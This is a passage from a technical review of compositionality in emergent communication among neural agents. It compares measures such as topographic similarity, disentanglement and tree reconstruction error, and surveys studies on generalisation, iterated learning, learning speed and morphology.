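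| red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The compositional code reproduces the meaning distances exactly and scores 1. The holistic code scores −0.5 because the two pairs of objects that differ most have messages only one symbol apart. All 16 non-compositional codes score −0.5, including the one that maps red circle to aa, red square to bb, blue circle to ab and blue square to ba. The other eight score 1, so the average over all 24 codes is 0.

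### Two measures of disentanglement

A high topographic similarity doesn't show what kind of structure a code has. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* therefore introduced two more specific measures. Positional disentanglement is high if each position in the message informs the receiver about a single attribute. For position $j$, let $s_j$ be the symbol there, let $a_1^j$ be the attribute with which it shares the most information, and let $a_2^j$ be the runner-up. With $I$ for mutual information, $H$ for entropy (the average uncertainty about a value) and $L$ for message length,

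$$\mathrm{posdis} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \frac{I(s_j; a_1^j) - I(s_j; a_2^j)}{H(s_j)}.$$

Bag-of-symbols disentanglement ignores order and looks only at how often each symbol occurs. For a vocabulary of $V$ symbols, let $n_j$ be the number of times that symbol $j$ appears in a message. Then

$$\mathrm{bosdis} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V} \frac{I(n_j; a_1^j) - I(n_j; a_2^j)}{H(n_j)}.$$

The table below shows how five codes for the four objects score on all three measures. Each code lists its messages in the order red circle, red square, blue circle, blue square.

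| Code | Messages | Topographic similarity | Positional | Bag-of-symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional | aa, ab, ba, bb | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Holistic | aa, ba, bb, ab | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| A separate symbol for each value | ac, ad, bc, bd | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, with free word order | ac, ad, cb, bd | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 |
| The same, with a synonym for red | ac, ed, bc, bd | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.6 |

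Only the code with a separate symbol for each value gets the maximum score on all three measures. The bag-of-symbols measure ranks the holistic code above the compositional one because every square in the holistic code has exactly one a and every circle has none or two, while the number of a's in the compositional code doesn't separate red from blue or circles from squares. Reversing a single message, from bc to cb, halves a code's topographic similarity, although anyone who knew the four symbols could still read it. Using e for red when the object is a square lowers all three scores, although someone who knows both words for red can read the message just as easily.

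A meaning split across positions causes a different problem. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* includes a hand-made language in which the first two symbols jointly give one attribute and the third gives the other. It has perfect positional disentanglement, but its topographic similarity is 0.82 and its bag-of-symbols score is 0.42. A measure called residual entropy handles this case by allowing a group of positions to express an attribute. It divides the positions into one group $p_i$ for each of the $N$ attributes $A_i$, and searches for the division that leaves the least uncertainty:

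$$\mathrm{re} = \min_{p} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{H(A_i \mid m[p_i])}{H(A_i)}.$$

Here $m[p_i]$ stands for the symbols in group $i$, and 0 is the best score. The split language and the compositional code for four objects both score 0, while the holistic code scores 0.5. The drawback is that the number of possible divisions grows very quickly with message length.

Other measures count how reliably symbols and concepts occur together. Context independence averages the following product over all $n$ concepts, where $s_c$ is the symbol most closely tied to concept $c$:

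$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c} p(s_c \mid c)\, p(c \mid s_c).$$

Synonyms lower the first factor and ambiguous symbols lower the second. Conflict counting works similarly, but it assigns each symbol a main meaning for each position, then counts the exceptions.

These measures also often disagree on learned protocols. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* reports that, across its trained pairs, topographic similarity correlated at only 0.08 with positional disentanglement and 0.38 with the bag-of-symbols measure. Topographic similarity and the bag-of-symbols measure also fell as the number of available messages grew, although a good measure of structure shouldn't depend much on how many spare messages are available.

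### Negation, word order and other complex rules

So far, each part of a message has named a set of objects, and the whole message has picked out the objects that belong to all of them. "Blue circle" works this way, but "biggest apple" doesn't, because there is no set of biggest things to overlap with the apples. Researchers call the first kind of composition trivial and all other kinds non-trivial. Steinert-Threlkeld (2019), in *Towards the Emergence of Non-trivial Compositionality*, argues that the distinction between content words, such as nouns and verbs, and function words, such as determiners and auxiliaries, requires non-trivial composition. The paper also proves that common assumptions in earlier signalling models could produce only trivial composition. In its own game, where the context varies, neural agents learned a two-part code. According to Freeborn, some signals named a property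 such as size, and others showed whether the target had the most or the least of it.

Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020), in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, tested whether the usual measures recognise such rules. They wrote nine codes by hand, most of them for objects with 25 colours and 25 shapes. One was trivially compositional, six were non-trivially compositional, and two had no structure. In one of the non-trivial codes, the only word for a shape meant "box", and the sender referred to a circle as "not box". Another used the same symbols for colours in first position and shapes in second, as the four-object code does with a and b. In a third, the researchers numbered the colours and shapes, and the first symbol gave the difference between an object's two numbers while the second gave their sum. Recovering the colour or the shape takes simple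 arithmetic on both symbols. For colour 7 and shape 3, the symbols stand for 4 and 10, and half their total gives the colour, 7.

Topographic similarity and the two disentanglement measures detected only the simplest of these rules, such as negation and word order. Generalisation was no better as a measure. When Korbak and colleagues trained new receivers on 80% of a code's messages and tested them on the rest, accuracy was low for five of the six non-trivial codes. They suggest that the receivers weren't powerful enough to learn the rules. If so, a low score may depend more on the receiver than on the code.

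Only one of the seven measures, tree reconstruction error, gave high marks to all the non-trivial codes. It takes the definition of compositionality almost literally. A program learns a list of numbers for each concept and a composition rule $\circ$, and uses them to build an approximation $\hat{f}$ of the sender's code $f$:

$$\hat{f}(\langle \text{blue}, \text{circle} \rangle) = \hat{f}(\text{blue}) \circ \hat{f}(\text{circle}).$$

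The score is the average distance between $\hat{f}$ and $f$ after the program has fitted everything as well as it can, so a low score indicates a compositional code. The result depends on the choice of $\circ$. The measure worked when $\circ$ was addition or a linear rule, but when it was a small neural network, the two codes without structure also got low scores because the network could fit them. Korbak and colleagues note that if $\circ$ can be any function, any language may count as compositional. Even the holistic code for four objects follows a rule, though calling the code holistic means judging that rule too contrived: the second symbol gives the colour, and the first separates the red circle and the blue square from the other two objects.

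Mu and Goodman use a related method for their games about sets. They train separate models for "and", "or" and "not", then check how well these models predict the sender's messages.

### Variation as in human languages

Human languages are compositional even though free word order, synonyms and ambiguous words are common in them. Conklin and Smith (2023) therefore argue in *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks* that the usual measures track regularity (having only one way to express each thing) rather than compositionality, and that learned protocols are compositional but irregular. The paper is also a chapter of Conklin's thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025).

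Their agents played a reconstruction game with three-part meanings such as "Ollie loves Osgood", made from 25 possible subjects, 25 verbs and 25 objects. Messages had up to six characters, with 26 to choose from. Conklin and Smith measured four kinds of variation, each on a scale from 0 for perfectly regular to 1 for maximally variable. Synonymy is the uncertainty about the character for a known word, and homonymy is the uncertainty about the word for a known character:

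$$\mathrm{synonymy} = \frac{H(\text{char} \mid \text{word})}{\log n_{\text{char}}}, \qquad \mathrm{homonymy} = \frac{H(\text{word} \mid \text{char})}{\log n_{\text{word}}}.$$

Both use the position where the uncertainty is lowest and then average over the language. The other two measures start from $F_r(p)$, the average uncertainty about the character in position $p$ when one knows the word in role $r$ (subject, verb or object). It is low if that position reliably expresses that role. Word-order freedom is the lowest value of $F_r(p)$ over all positions, divided by $\log n_{\text{char}}$ and averaged over roles. Entanglement shows whether two roles share the same positions:

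$$\mathrm{entanglement} = 1 - \operatorname*{mean}_{r, r'} \frac{\max_p \lvert F_r(p) - F_{r'}(p) \rvert}{\max_p \max\big(F_r(p), F_{r'}(p)\big)}.$$

Conklin and Smith trained networks of three sizes, with 20 runs each. All were about 97.5% accurate on ordinary unseen sentences, and between 73% and 82% accurate on a harder set that combined words in less familiar ways. Average variation was 0.50 for the small networks, 0.56 for the medium ones and 0.69 for the large ones, compared with 0.03 for a perfectly regular language and 0.99 for a random one. Topographic similarity was only 0.14 to 0.21, but even the perfectly regular language scored 0.62 rather than 1. Even the small-network run with the freest word order had a recognisable pattern, with verbs mostly at the start of the message, subjects in the middle and objects at the end.

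This is good evidence that low scores don't imply a lack of structure. The further claim that the protocols are compositional relies on Conklin and Smith's assumption that generalisation is itself the sign of compositionality. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* rejects that assumption because accuracy on new inputs doesn't reveal how the agents achieve it. Variation scores between 0.5 and 0.69 are also compatible with a code that is partly regular and partly memorised.

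### Should the field settle on two measures?

In May 2026, Bailey and colleagues recommended that researchers converge on topographic similarity and generalisation, each of which already appears in 26 of the studies they reviewed. They consider methods such as tree reconstruction error the most direct and reliable, but these require the analyst to know which concepts the messages express and in what order to combine them. As far as they know, only topographic similarity and generalisation have worked when the concepts are uncertain, as with photographs. They also want several versions of topographic similarity that use different distance measures, so that free word order and synonyms no longer lower a code's score.

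Changing the distance can correct the score for one code and distort it for another. They suggest Jaccard similarity, which compares the sets of symbols in two messages and ignores order. For the four-object code with free word order, this raises topographic similarity from 0.5 to 1. For the original compositional code, it lowers the score from 1 to 0, because ab and ba contain the same symbols but stand for objects that differ in both colour and shape. Researchers can also obtain a high score more easily if they choose the distance after seeing the messages.

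Photographs pose a second problem because there is no agreed list of attributes for calculating the distance between their meanings. Two studies used an image-recognition network to measure how similar the pictures were, and found that topographic similarity was a poor guide to generalisation. Bailey and colleagues prefer to measure similarity with the agents' own representations. But Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents learned to represent a cabin in a field and a telephone as nearly identical. A sender that gave those two pictures similar messages would raise its topographic similarity score, although a person would find the messages baffling.

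A single score also gives little help in fixing a protocol. Carmeli and colleagues object that the common measures are as opaque as the protocols they assess, because a low score doesn't show what is wrong.

Generalisation tests the receiver as well as the sender. Freeborn's receiver with an urn for each pair of signals would fail on any pair it had never received, however orderly the messages, and topographic similarity would not detect this. But if success on new inputs counts as proof of compositional structure, no experiment could find that the structure makes no difference to success. Whether it makes a difference is the question that matters most for the proposed remedy, and to test it researchers have to score the messages separately from the agents' accuracy.

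## Whether compositionality improves generalisation, learning and transfer

To test whether compositional structure helps, researchers need to compare codes that have a lot of it with codes that have little. Ordinary training rarely produces a strongly compositional code, so they have developed several ways to encourage one. Some methods restrict agents' symbols or memory, and others repeatedly expose the code to new learners.

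### Restricting vocabulary and memory

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, blocked the alternatives to a compositional code one at a time. In their game, an answerer sees an object that has one of four colours, four styles and four shapes. A questioner can't see the object and has to find out two of its attributes, such as colour and shape. The questioner asks two questions and the answerer replies to each in turn, always with a single symbol. The agents trained on 80% of the 64 objects and learned to win almost every round on those in every version of the game.

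When Kottur and colleagues gave each agent 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pair of symbols. The agents succeeded on only 25.6% of unseen objects because they had no agreed pairs for those objects. The researchers then cut the vocabulary to three question symbols (one per attribute) and 12 answer symbols (one per value), but the code still wasn't compositional. The questioner used its first symbol to specify both attributes, and the answerer encoded the two values jointly across its two answers, so the second answer could not be interpreted without the first.

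In the last version, the answerer had only four symbols and lost its memory between rounds. It could no longer tell a first question from a second one, so its answer could depend only on the object and the current question. The symbols then acquired stable meanings. The questioner used X to ask about colour and Y to ask about shape, and the answer 1 to question X always meant blue. The agents still made mistakes on unseen objects, but these were mistakes such as giving the wrong colour when asked about colour.

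This method requires the experimenter to know how many attributes and values there are, which is rarely possible with photographs. Bailey and colleagues conclude more generally from the literature that compositionality clearly requires agents to have fewer symbols than meanings, so that they must reuse symbols. Agents can still need many possible messages. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, agents with many objects to describe learned the game only when they had more possible messages than objects. The smallest number of messages that worked was on average 5.9 times the number of objects.

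### Replacing receivers and passing codes on

A code is easier to keep using when receivers change if new receivers can learn it quickly. Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, used this idea in a referential game with eight colours, four shapes and five candidates. Every 6,000 training steps, they kept the sender but replaced the receiver with an untrained one. After 50 receivers, the average topographic similarity of the sender's code was 0.59. Senders that kept one receiver for the same 300,000 steps averaged 0.51, and their codes became harder to teach as training went on. Both groups won about 97% of rounds. Each average comes from 1,000 runs, so the difference is reliable, but it is small, and 0.59 is far below the maximum of 1.

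Li and Bowling expected a group of receivers of different ages to work better, since replacing them one at a time changes the sender's task less abruptly, but the group did worse. With ten receivers replaced in turn, topographic similarity stayed at about 0.56, and replacing all ten at once brought it back to 0.59. Li and Bowling suggest that an abrupt change helps by making the sender's choice of messages more random again, which lets it move to a different code.

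Dagan, Hupkes and Bruni (2020), in *Co-evolution of language and agents in referential games*, replaced a quarter of a population of 32 agents every 5,000 steps. In one version, the newcomers were variations on the most successful agents' network designs instead of untrained copies of a standard design. Every measure they considered improved more than it did with replacement alone, so the best code may depend on which networks learn it.

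Replacing the receiver is a simplified form of iterated learning, a method that the linguist Simon Kirby developed to study the origins of language. *Compositionality Through Language Transmission, using Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes how a teacher passes its language to a student, the student becomes the next teacher, and the cycle repeats over many generations. In Kirby's simulations, random languages became increasingly compositional.

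A 2008 experiment by Kirby and colleagues shows why ease of learning isn't enough on its own. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes how human participants learned an invented language for moving coloured shapes, and how what they remembered became the next participant's lesson. The language became easy to learn but lost distinctions, and every object that moved horizontally was eventually called "tuge". In a second experiment, when several scenes shared a word, the researchers kept only one of them for the next participant. The language then developed word parts with their own meanings, such as the prefix "l-" for blue and the suffix "-plo" for bouncing.

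For artificial agents, the game itself creates the pressure to keep distinctions. *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (2020) was among the first works to apply the full iterated learning method to neural networks. Typically, a sender and a receiver play the game, then a new sender learns to imitate the old one's messages and takes its place when play resumes.

Jarvis and colleagues explain mathematically why the method works in a simplified case. Their networks are linear, and their mapping from meanings to signals breaks down into patterns, each linking a group of meanings to a group of signals with a certain strength. Each generation stops training before it has learned everything, and its outputs become the next generation's lessons. If the network has a hidden layer between input and output, a pattern's strength in generation $G$ after training time $t$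 is

$$\pi_G(t) = \frac{\pi_{G-1}}{1 - \Big(1 - \dfrac{\pi_{G-1}}{\pi_0}\Big)\, e^{-2\,\delta\,\pi_{G-1}\,t/\tau}}.$$

Here $\pi_{G-1}$ is the strength the previous generation reached, $\pi_0$ is a tiny starting value, $\delta$ depends on the inputs, and $\tau$ sets the pace of learning. Because $\pi_{G-1}$ is also in the exponent, each generation learns a weak pattern more slowly than a strong one.

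Suppose that a regular pattern shared by many objects has a strength of 1 and an irregular one has a strength of 0.25, with $\pi_0 = 0.001$, $\delta = \tau = 1$, and each generation stopped at $t = 10$. Over three generations, the regular pattern stays at 1.00, while the irregular one falls to 0.09, then 0.006, then 0.001, which is practically its starting value. In a network without a hidden layer, learning speed doesn't depend on the pattern's strength, so strong and weak patterns with the same $\delta$ fade in the same proportion until no language is left. Jarvis and colleagues also prove that stopping a single generation early can't guarantee the same result as several generations.

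According to the theory, iterated learning can only strengthen structure that the language already has, and can't uncover regularity in the input features. An earlier experiment with nonlinear networks is consistent with this. In *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019), agents communicated how many objects of two kinds they saw. Compositional codes became dominant over generations when the input listed the two numbers separately, and a fairly regular code developed from images. Compositional codes didn't develop when the input was a "bag" of objects. Guo (2019), in *Emergence of Numeric Concepts in Multi-Agent Autonomous Communication*, concludes that compositional codes need both inputs whose features are already separate and a method such as iterated learning to amplify the agents' slight tendency towards regular codes.

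### Two newer methods

Elberg, del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*, present a version of iterated learning called CELEBI for a reconstruction game with pictures. It makes three changes to the usual procedure:

- The receiver tries to rebuild the picture after every symbol, not just at the end. The sender's loss is $\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\lambda^i E_i$, where $C$ is the message length, $E_i$ is the error after $i$ symbols, and $\lambda$ (1.5 in the best version) gives later attempts more weight. A sender therefore gains by making each symbol useful on its own.
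- A new sender doesn't copy its predecessor's messages. It learns to send messages from which the old receiver rebuilds the same final picture, which leaves it free to find a more regular code with the same result.
- While it imitates, the new sender also earns a bonus for giving different pictures messages that differ in many positions.

On computer-generated pictures of simple three-dimensional scenes, topographic similarity rose from 0.244 to 0.292, and the number of symbols needed for a good reconstruction fell from 10 to 7. On pictures of a robot arm, topographic similarity rose from 0.133 to 0.153. The gains were consistent over ten runs, but both codes are still far from compositional by this measure. Reconstruction error fell slightly on the simple scenes but rose from 0.015 to about 0.020 on the robot arm, so a more regular code didn't always give better reconstructions.

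Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026) report a much larger effect in *CTD*. Their method, Composition through Decomposition, teaches single concepts before combinations of them. The sender has a codebook, a list of learnable vectors that each serve as one symbol. It first sees several targets that share exactly one concept, such as a blue circle and a blue square, and learns a codebook entry for that concept. It then has to describe objects with several entries at once, and is tested on combinations that don't occur in training.

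On a dataset of 100,000 artificial objects with five attributes each, agents that skipped the first step succeeded 25% of the time, and agents that went through both steps succeeded every time. On pictures of coloured shapes, the figures were 26% and 99%. The agents could also compose without training in the second step, succeeding 100% of the time on the artificial objects and 81% on the shapes. On both datasets, each symbol corresponded to exactly one concept. The first step must include several targets, because with only one the match between symbols and concepts was nearly random.

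The method needs training examples already grouped by concept, so the agents no longer have to discover the parts themselves. Messages also have a fixed length that matches the number of concepts to convey. The results were less conclusive on photographs of everyday scenes.

### Unseen combinations

None of the methods described so far can settle by itself whether a compositional code causes better generalisation. The first step of Carmeli and colleagues' method improves the code, but it also gives the agents extra information about which features matter. In one of their tests, the objects appeared as QR codes, in which neighbouring pixels have no separate meaning. Agents that skipped the first step still recognised new objects 98% of the time, although their symbols hardly matched the underlying concepts (0.17, where 1 is a perfect match).

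The most influential evidence against a link is in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*. Its agents played a reconstruction game with objects of two to four attributes, training on a random 90% of the possible objects and being tested on the rest. In only four of 141 combinations of settings did at least one of three measures of compositionality correlate significantly, across runs, with accuracy on the unseen objects. In the best-studied setting, with two attributes of 100 values each, codes that were more than 98% accurate on new objects had topographic similarities from 0.11 to 0.64.

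The result is weaker than it looks. Most settings had at most ten runs, and with ten runs a correlation has to be about 0.8 to pass the researchers' significance threshold. Very few runs produced strongly compositional codes, so the comparison was mostly between codes with little structure and codes with somewhat more. Some of the codes may also have had structure that the measures missed, as Conklin and Smith argue for codes with synonyms and free word order.

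The same experiments did show a benefit at high scores. Among codes that scored above 0.5 on positional disentanglement, 90% were more than 80% accurate on new objects. The paper concludes that this kind of compositionality is sufficient but not necessary for generalisation. A high score on topographic similarity was a much weaker guarantee, since only 11% of the codes above 0.5 reached that accuracy.

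Agents can generalise without a compositional code in this test partly because the training data are dense. With two attributes of 100 values each, say colour and shape, there are 10,000 objects. The agents train on about 9,000, so they see each colour with about 90 of the 100 shapes. A receiver may then interpret a new message correctly because it resembles many familiar ones, even if no symbol has one fixed meaning.

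Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, therefore made the value 0 rare. They kept the game with two attributes of 100 values, numbered 0 to 99, but included 0 in only three training objects: (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0). The harder test used the other 196 objects that contain a 0. An ideal learner of a compositional code could pass, because the message for (0,0) already contains the symbol for 0 in each attribute.

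They compared the earlier study's networks with networks that use a modified attention mechanism, which lets a network focus on particular parts of its input as it produces each part of its output. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

| | Earlier networks | Networks with modified attention |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary unseen objects | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy on unseen objects with the rare value | 0.00 | 0.42 |
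| Positional disentanglement | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Topographic similarity | 0.53 | 0.83 |

The two groups differ little on ordinary unseen objects but completely on the rare value. No run with a low score for positional disentanglement or topographic similarity passed the harder test, but many runs with high scores failed it. Auersperger and Pecina therefore reverse the earlier conclusion and call compositionality necessary but not sufficient. When agents failed, they usually got the other value right and replaced the rare one with the same wrong value, whatever it was paired with. Results clustered near 0, 0.5 and 1, depending on whether the agents could convey the rare value in neither position, one or both.

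This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the code either, because the two groups had different networks as well as different codes. In a second experiment, Auersperger and Pecina wrote a perfectly regular code by hand and taught it to receivers of both kinds. The receivers with modified attention got the rare value right every time, and the earlier kind only 44% of the time. Reducing the earlier kind to a fifth of its size raised this to 81%, probably because a smaller network can memorise less. A compositional code thus makes generalisation from a few examples possible, but whether it happens depends on the receiver.

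Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, did isolate the code, by writing the messages themselves and training only receivers. Each object had two attributes, $i_1$ and $i_2$, with 31 values each. One code simply listed the two values. The other sent their difference and sum, much like one of Korbak and colleagues' hand-made codes:

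$$m_1 = (i_1 - i_2) \bmod 31, \qquad m_2 = (i_1 + i_2) \bmod 31,$$

where "mod 31" means the remainder after division by 31. Neither symbol of the second code gives either attribute on its own, so it isn't compositional in the usual sense. The next table gives the accuracy of one type of receiver on unseen objects in two tasks.

| | Task: recover both attributes | Task: report their difference and sum |
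|---|---|---|
| Code that lists the attributes | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| Code that sends difference and sum | 0.08 | 0.97 |

In a third task, where the receiver had to output other combinations of the two values, both codes had zero accuracy. Kharitonov and Baroni conclude that a compositional code has no advantage independent of the task, and suggest that researchers might do better to aim directly for the properties they want, such as fast learning and generalisation.

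The table also supports a narrower claim in favour of structure. In both successful cases, each symbol stands for one thing that the receiver has to report. The second code is not compositional relative to the attributes, but it is fully compositional relative to the difference and the sum. Auersperger and Pecina accept the result but argue that real-world features recur in many situations and matter for many tasks, which is why languages have a word for water and not one for "water and the wind is blowing". Whether compositionality helps therefore depends on whether the parts of the code match features that the agents will keep needing.

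The evidence that structure helps is clearest when learners study an existing language from few examples. Galke, Ram and Raviv (2024), in *Deep neural networks and humans both benefit from compositional language structure*, used ten small languages that groups of people had invented in an earlier experiment to describe four shapes moving in various directions. Each language had 23 labelled scenes, and the languages' structure scores (a form of topographic similarity) ranged from 0.09 to 0.85. They taught these languages to 1,000 small recurrent networks, 100 for each language, and to GPT-3.5, a large language model, which was given the 23 labels in its prompt. They then had the networks and GPT-3.5 label unseen scenes, and compared these labels with those of 100 people who had learned the same languages.

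All three kinds of learner labelled new scenes more systematically when the language was more structured, and the networks' labels were closer to people's. Learners could learn all the languages with enough practice. Over time, the advantage of structure faded for memorising known labels but grew for labelling new scenes.

Part of this result follows from how the researchers measured it. New scenes have no correct label, so the generalisation score is the correlation between differences in meaning and differences in label, taken between known and new scenes. This is nearly the same as the structure score. A network that learned an unstructured language perfectly and labelled new scenes in the same unstructured way would get a low score. Separate networks also chose more similar labels for new scenes when the language was structured, and that finding doesn't have this problem. The study didn't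 test the labels in a game, since no receiver had to act on them.

The four studies differ mainly in where the code comes from and what the test leaves out:

| Study | Source of the code | Unseen in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* | The agents | A random tenth of the objects | Almost no correlation with structure |
| Kharitonov and Baroni | The researchers | A random fifth of the objects | Best code depends on the task |
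| Auersperger and Pecina | The agents | Objects with a value seen three times | Only structured codes succeeded, and not always |
| Galke and colleagues | People | New combinations after 23 examples | More structure, more systematic labels |

These results are consistent if compositional structure matters little when training covers nearly every combination, and more when it covers few. Even then, structure isn't the only way to improve generalisation. Rita and colleagues trained on a tiny share of their objects and greatly raised accuracy on new ones by stopping receivers from memorising, although the codes remained only loosely structured.

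### Learning a code from its users

A compositional code takes fewer examples to learn, and the saving grows with the number of things to describe. Take ten colours and ten shapes, and a code that uses one position for colour and the other for shape. If a learner knows this much, but not which position is which, ten well-chosen examples are enough:

1. A red circle and a red square have one symbol in common. Its position must be the one for colour, and these two examples give the symbols for red, circle and square.
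2. Eight more examples, each with a new colour and a new shape, give eight more symbols for each.
3. The tenth colour must have the only symbol left over in the colour position.

To learn an arbitrary code for 10 colours and 10 shapes, the learner needs an example of every message but the last, or 99 examples. With $n$ colours and $n$ shapes, a compositional code takes $n$ examples and an arbitrary code takes $n^2 - 1$. That is two against three in the four-object game, and 100 against 9,999 with 100 colours and 100 shapes.

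A neural network has no built-in assumption that a code is compositional, so it needs more examples than a learner that has one. Li and Bowling tested whether networks benefit from compositionality at all. They wrote one perfectly compositional code for their 32 objects and 100 codes that assigned the same messages to the objects at random, then taught the codes to new receivers. The receivers learned the compositional code much faster. Only the assignment of messages to objects differed between the codes, so this is the cleanest evidence that structure itself speeds up learning.

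When agents invent their own codes, the more compositional codes also tend to be easier for new receivers to learn and generalise from. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* took senders from pairs that had generalised well, froze them, and trained new receivers on their messages. When the new receivers had the original architecture, positional disentanglement, a measure of compositionality, correlated at 0.87 with learning speed and at 0.80 with accuracy on unseen objects. The correlations were 0.71 and 0.55 for receivers a tenth the size, and 0.35 and 0.50 for a different type of network. Compositionality barely predicted how well the original receivers generalised, though. One explanation is that they learned alongside the sender and could adjust to its irregularities, whereas a new receiver has to learn a finished code.

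The benefit again depends on the task. In Kharitonov and Baroni's experiment, receivers needed 5.3 passes through the training data to learn the code that lists the attributes and 20.1 passes to learn the code with differences and sums. When the task was to report the difference and the sum, they needed 20.1 passes for the first code and 5.5 for the second.

### Other tasks and unfamiliar partners

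Kharitonov and Baroni's results also suggest that a code may transfer poorly to a new task if receivers can't learn the required calculation from their examples. The code that lists both attributes contains everything needed to calculate their sum, but receivers that had to report the difference and the sum got only 6% of new objects right.

Elberg and colleagues tested an easier kind of transfer by training a small network on 1,000 messages to name properties of the picture, such as the object's shape. On the simple scenes, its accuracy was 34% with messages from an ordinary reconstruction game and 45% with CELEBI's more regular messages. On the robot arm, the figures were 53% and 54% respectively. Two standard methods that represent a picture as a list of continuous numbers instead of a message gave 70% and 72% on the simple scenes and 58% on the robot arm. More structure made the messages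 somewhat more useful for a task the agents had never trained on, but they remained less useful than the continuous representations.

Compositionality doesn't raise the average score with strangers. There are eight compositional codes for the four objects, because colour can go first or second, and each attribute can use its two symbols either way round. If one agent uses the original compositional code and the other is equally likely to use any of the eight, the average is still one object in four, because one of the eight codes agrees on all four objects, two agree on two, and five agree on none. Compositionality changes only the spread, making complete agreement more likely (one chance in eight instead of one in 24) but also complete disagreement (five in eight instead of nine in 24). With ten colours, ten shapes and ten symbols, there are $2 \times (10!)^2$ compositional codes, or about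 26 trillion, so two strangers will almost never share one.

Structure starts to help agents that are new to each other once they can exchange examples or have learned from the same source. A newcomer that knows what kind of code to expect can talk about all hundred objects after seeing ten suitable messages. Galke and colleagues trained networks that never communicated with each other. Those that had learned the same structured language tended to give the same labels to scenes that none of them had seen. Networks that had learned the same unstructured language agreed less often, because the known labels gave them no shared pattern to extend to new scenes.

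## Morphology, word length and statistical likeness to human language

Most measures of compositionality treat each symbol in a message as a word with its own meaning. In human languages, a small stock of meaningless sounds or letters forms meaningful pieces, which in turn form words and sentences. Linguists call this double articulation. For example, the letters p, l, a and y mean nothing by themselves, but they form "play", which combines with "-ed" to form "played". Agents in referential games rarely need double articulation, because experimenters usually give them enough symbols for every colour and every shape to have its own.

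Some researchers have therefore asked whether protocols resemble human languages in more specific ways, such as how they build words or how long their common words are. This resemblance is a remedy only if it helps a new partner or a human reader understand the protocol.

### Concatenation, interleaving and fusion

Morphology is the part of grammar that builds words from morphemes. In concatenative morphology, unbroken morphemes follow one another, as in "play" plus "-ed". In non-concatenative morphology, morphemes interrupt each other. English has a few cases, such as "sang", where s_ng gives the verb and the vowel gives the past tense. Arabic does this systematically. The consonants k-t-b carry the idea of writing, and the vowels and other sounds around them supply the rest of the meaning, so *kataba* means "he wrote" and *yaktubu* means "he writes".

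In fusion, one piece of a word expresses several things. The ending of the Spanish verb *hablamos* ("we speak") marks the first person, the plural and the present tense, and the final *-o* of *hablo* ("I speak") marks the first person, the singular and the present tense. Much more rarely, a word fuses its root with its grammar, as "went" does for "go" and the past tense.

### A game modelled on verb forms

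Gilberti, Storks and Dai (2026), in *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication*, designed a reconstruction game to see which kinds of morphology agents develop. The sender had only eight characters and could write messages of up to nine characters. In most versions, one attribute had many values and the others had few, much as a language has many verb roots but few tenses and persons. The 42 × 2 × 3 version, for example, had 42 roots, two values of a second attribute and three of a third. With only eight characters for 42 roots, the agents had to combine characters to tell the roots apart. A comparison version had three attributes with 16 values each.

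Gilberti and colleagues trained eight pairs of small recurrent networks in each version, and nearly all reached 90% accuracy, the threshold for success. Some of the resulting messages had recognisable pieces. In one code, root number 10 appeared as the unbroken stretch *bebe* in messages such as hehgbebeb and ebcbgbebe. In another, one value of the small attribute appeared as repeated e's scattered through the message, which is closer to the Arabic pattern. They caution that they found these patterns by eye and that the receiver may not rely on them.

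In the *bebe* example, the six combinations of grammatical values for root 10 shared only three messages, so no receiver could recover all the grammar. The root made up 90% of the accuracy that training rewarded, so fixing this would have earned the agents little extra reward.

To measure concatenation, the researchers used byte-pair encoding, a compression method that repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring units. If *b* and *e* often appear together, it creates the unit *be*, and then perhaps *bebe*. They stopped at 96 units, about twice the number of attribute values, and counted the average number of units per message. A low count suggests that messages are built from unbroken pieces.

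They then added a toy rule of pronunciation, because human languages forbid some combinations of sounds. They numbered the characters and penalised the sender whenever two even or two odd characters stood next to each other:

$$L_{\text{articulation}} = 10 \sum_{i} a(s_i, s_{i+1}),$$

where $a$ is 1 if the neighbouring characters $s_i$ and $s_{i+1}$ are both even or both odd, and 0 otherwise. The table gives averages over the runs.

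| Attributes | Units per message, no rule | Units per message, with rule | Topographic similarity, no rule | Topographic similarity, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 × 16 | 3.82 | 3.53 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 42 × 2 × 3 | 3.26 | 2.34 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 42 × 2 × 2 × 2 | 2.69 | 2.33 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 42 × 6 | 2.69 | 2.33 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The rule lowered the number of units in every version. Gilberti and colleagues conclude that ease of pronunciation pushes codes towards concatenation and suggest that this may help explain why concatenation dominates in human languages.

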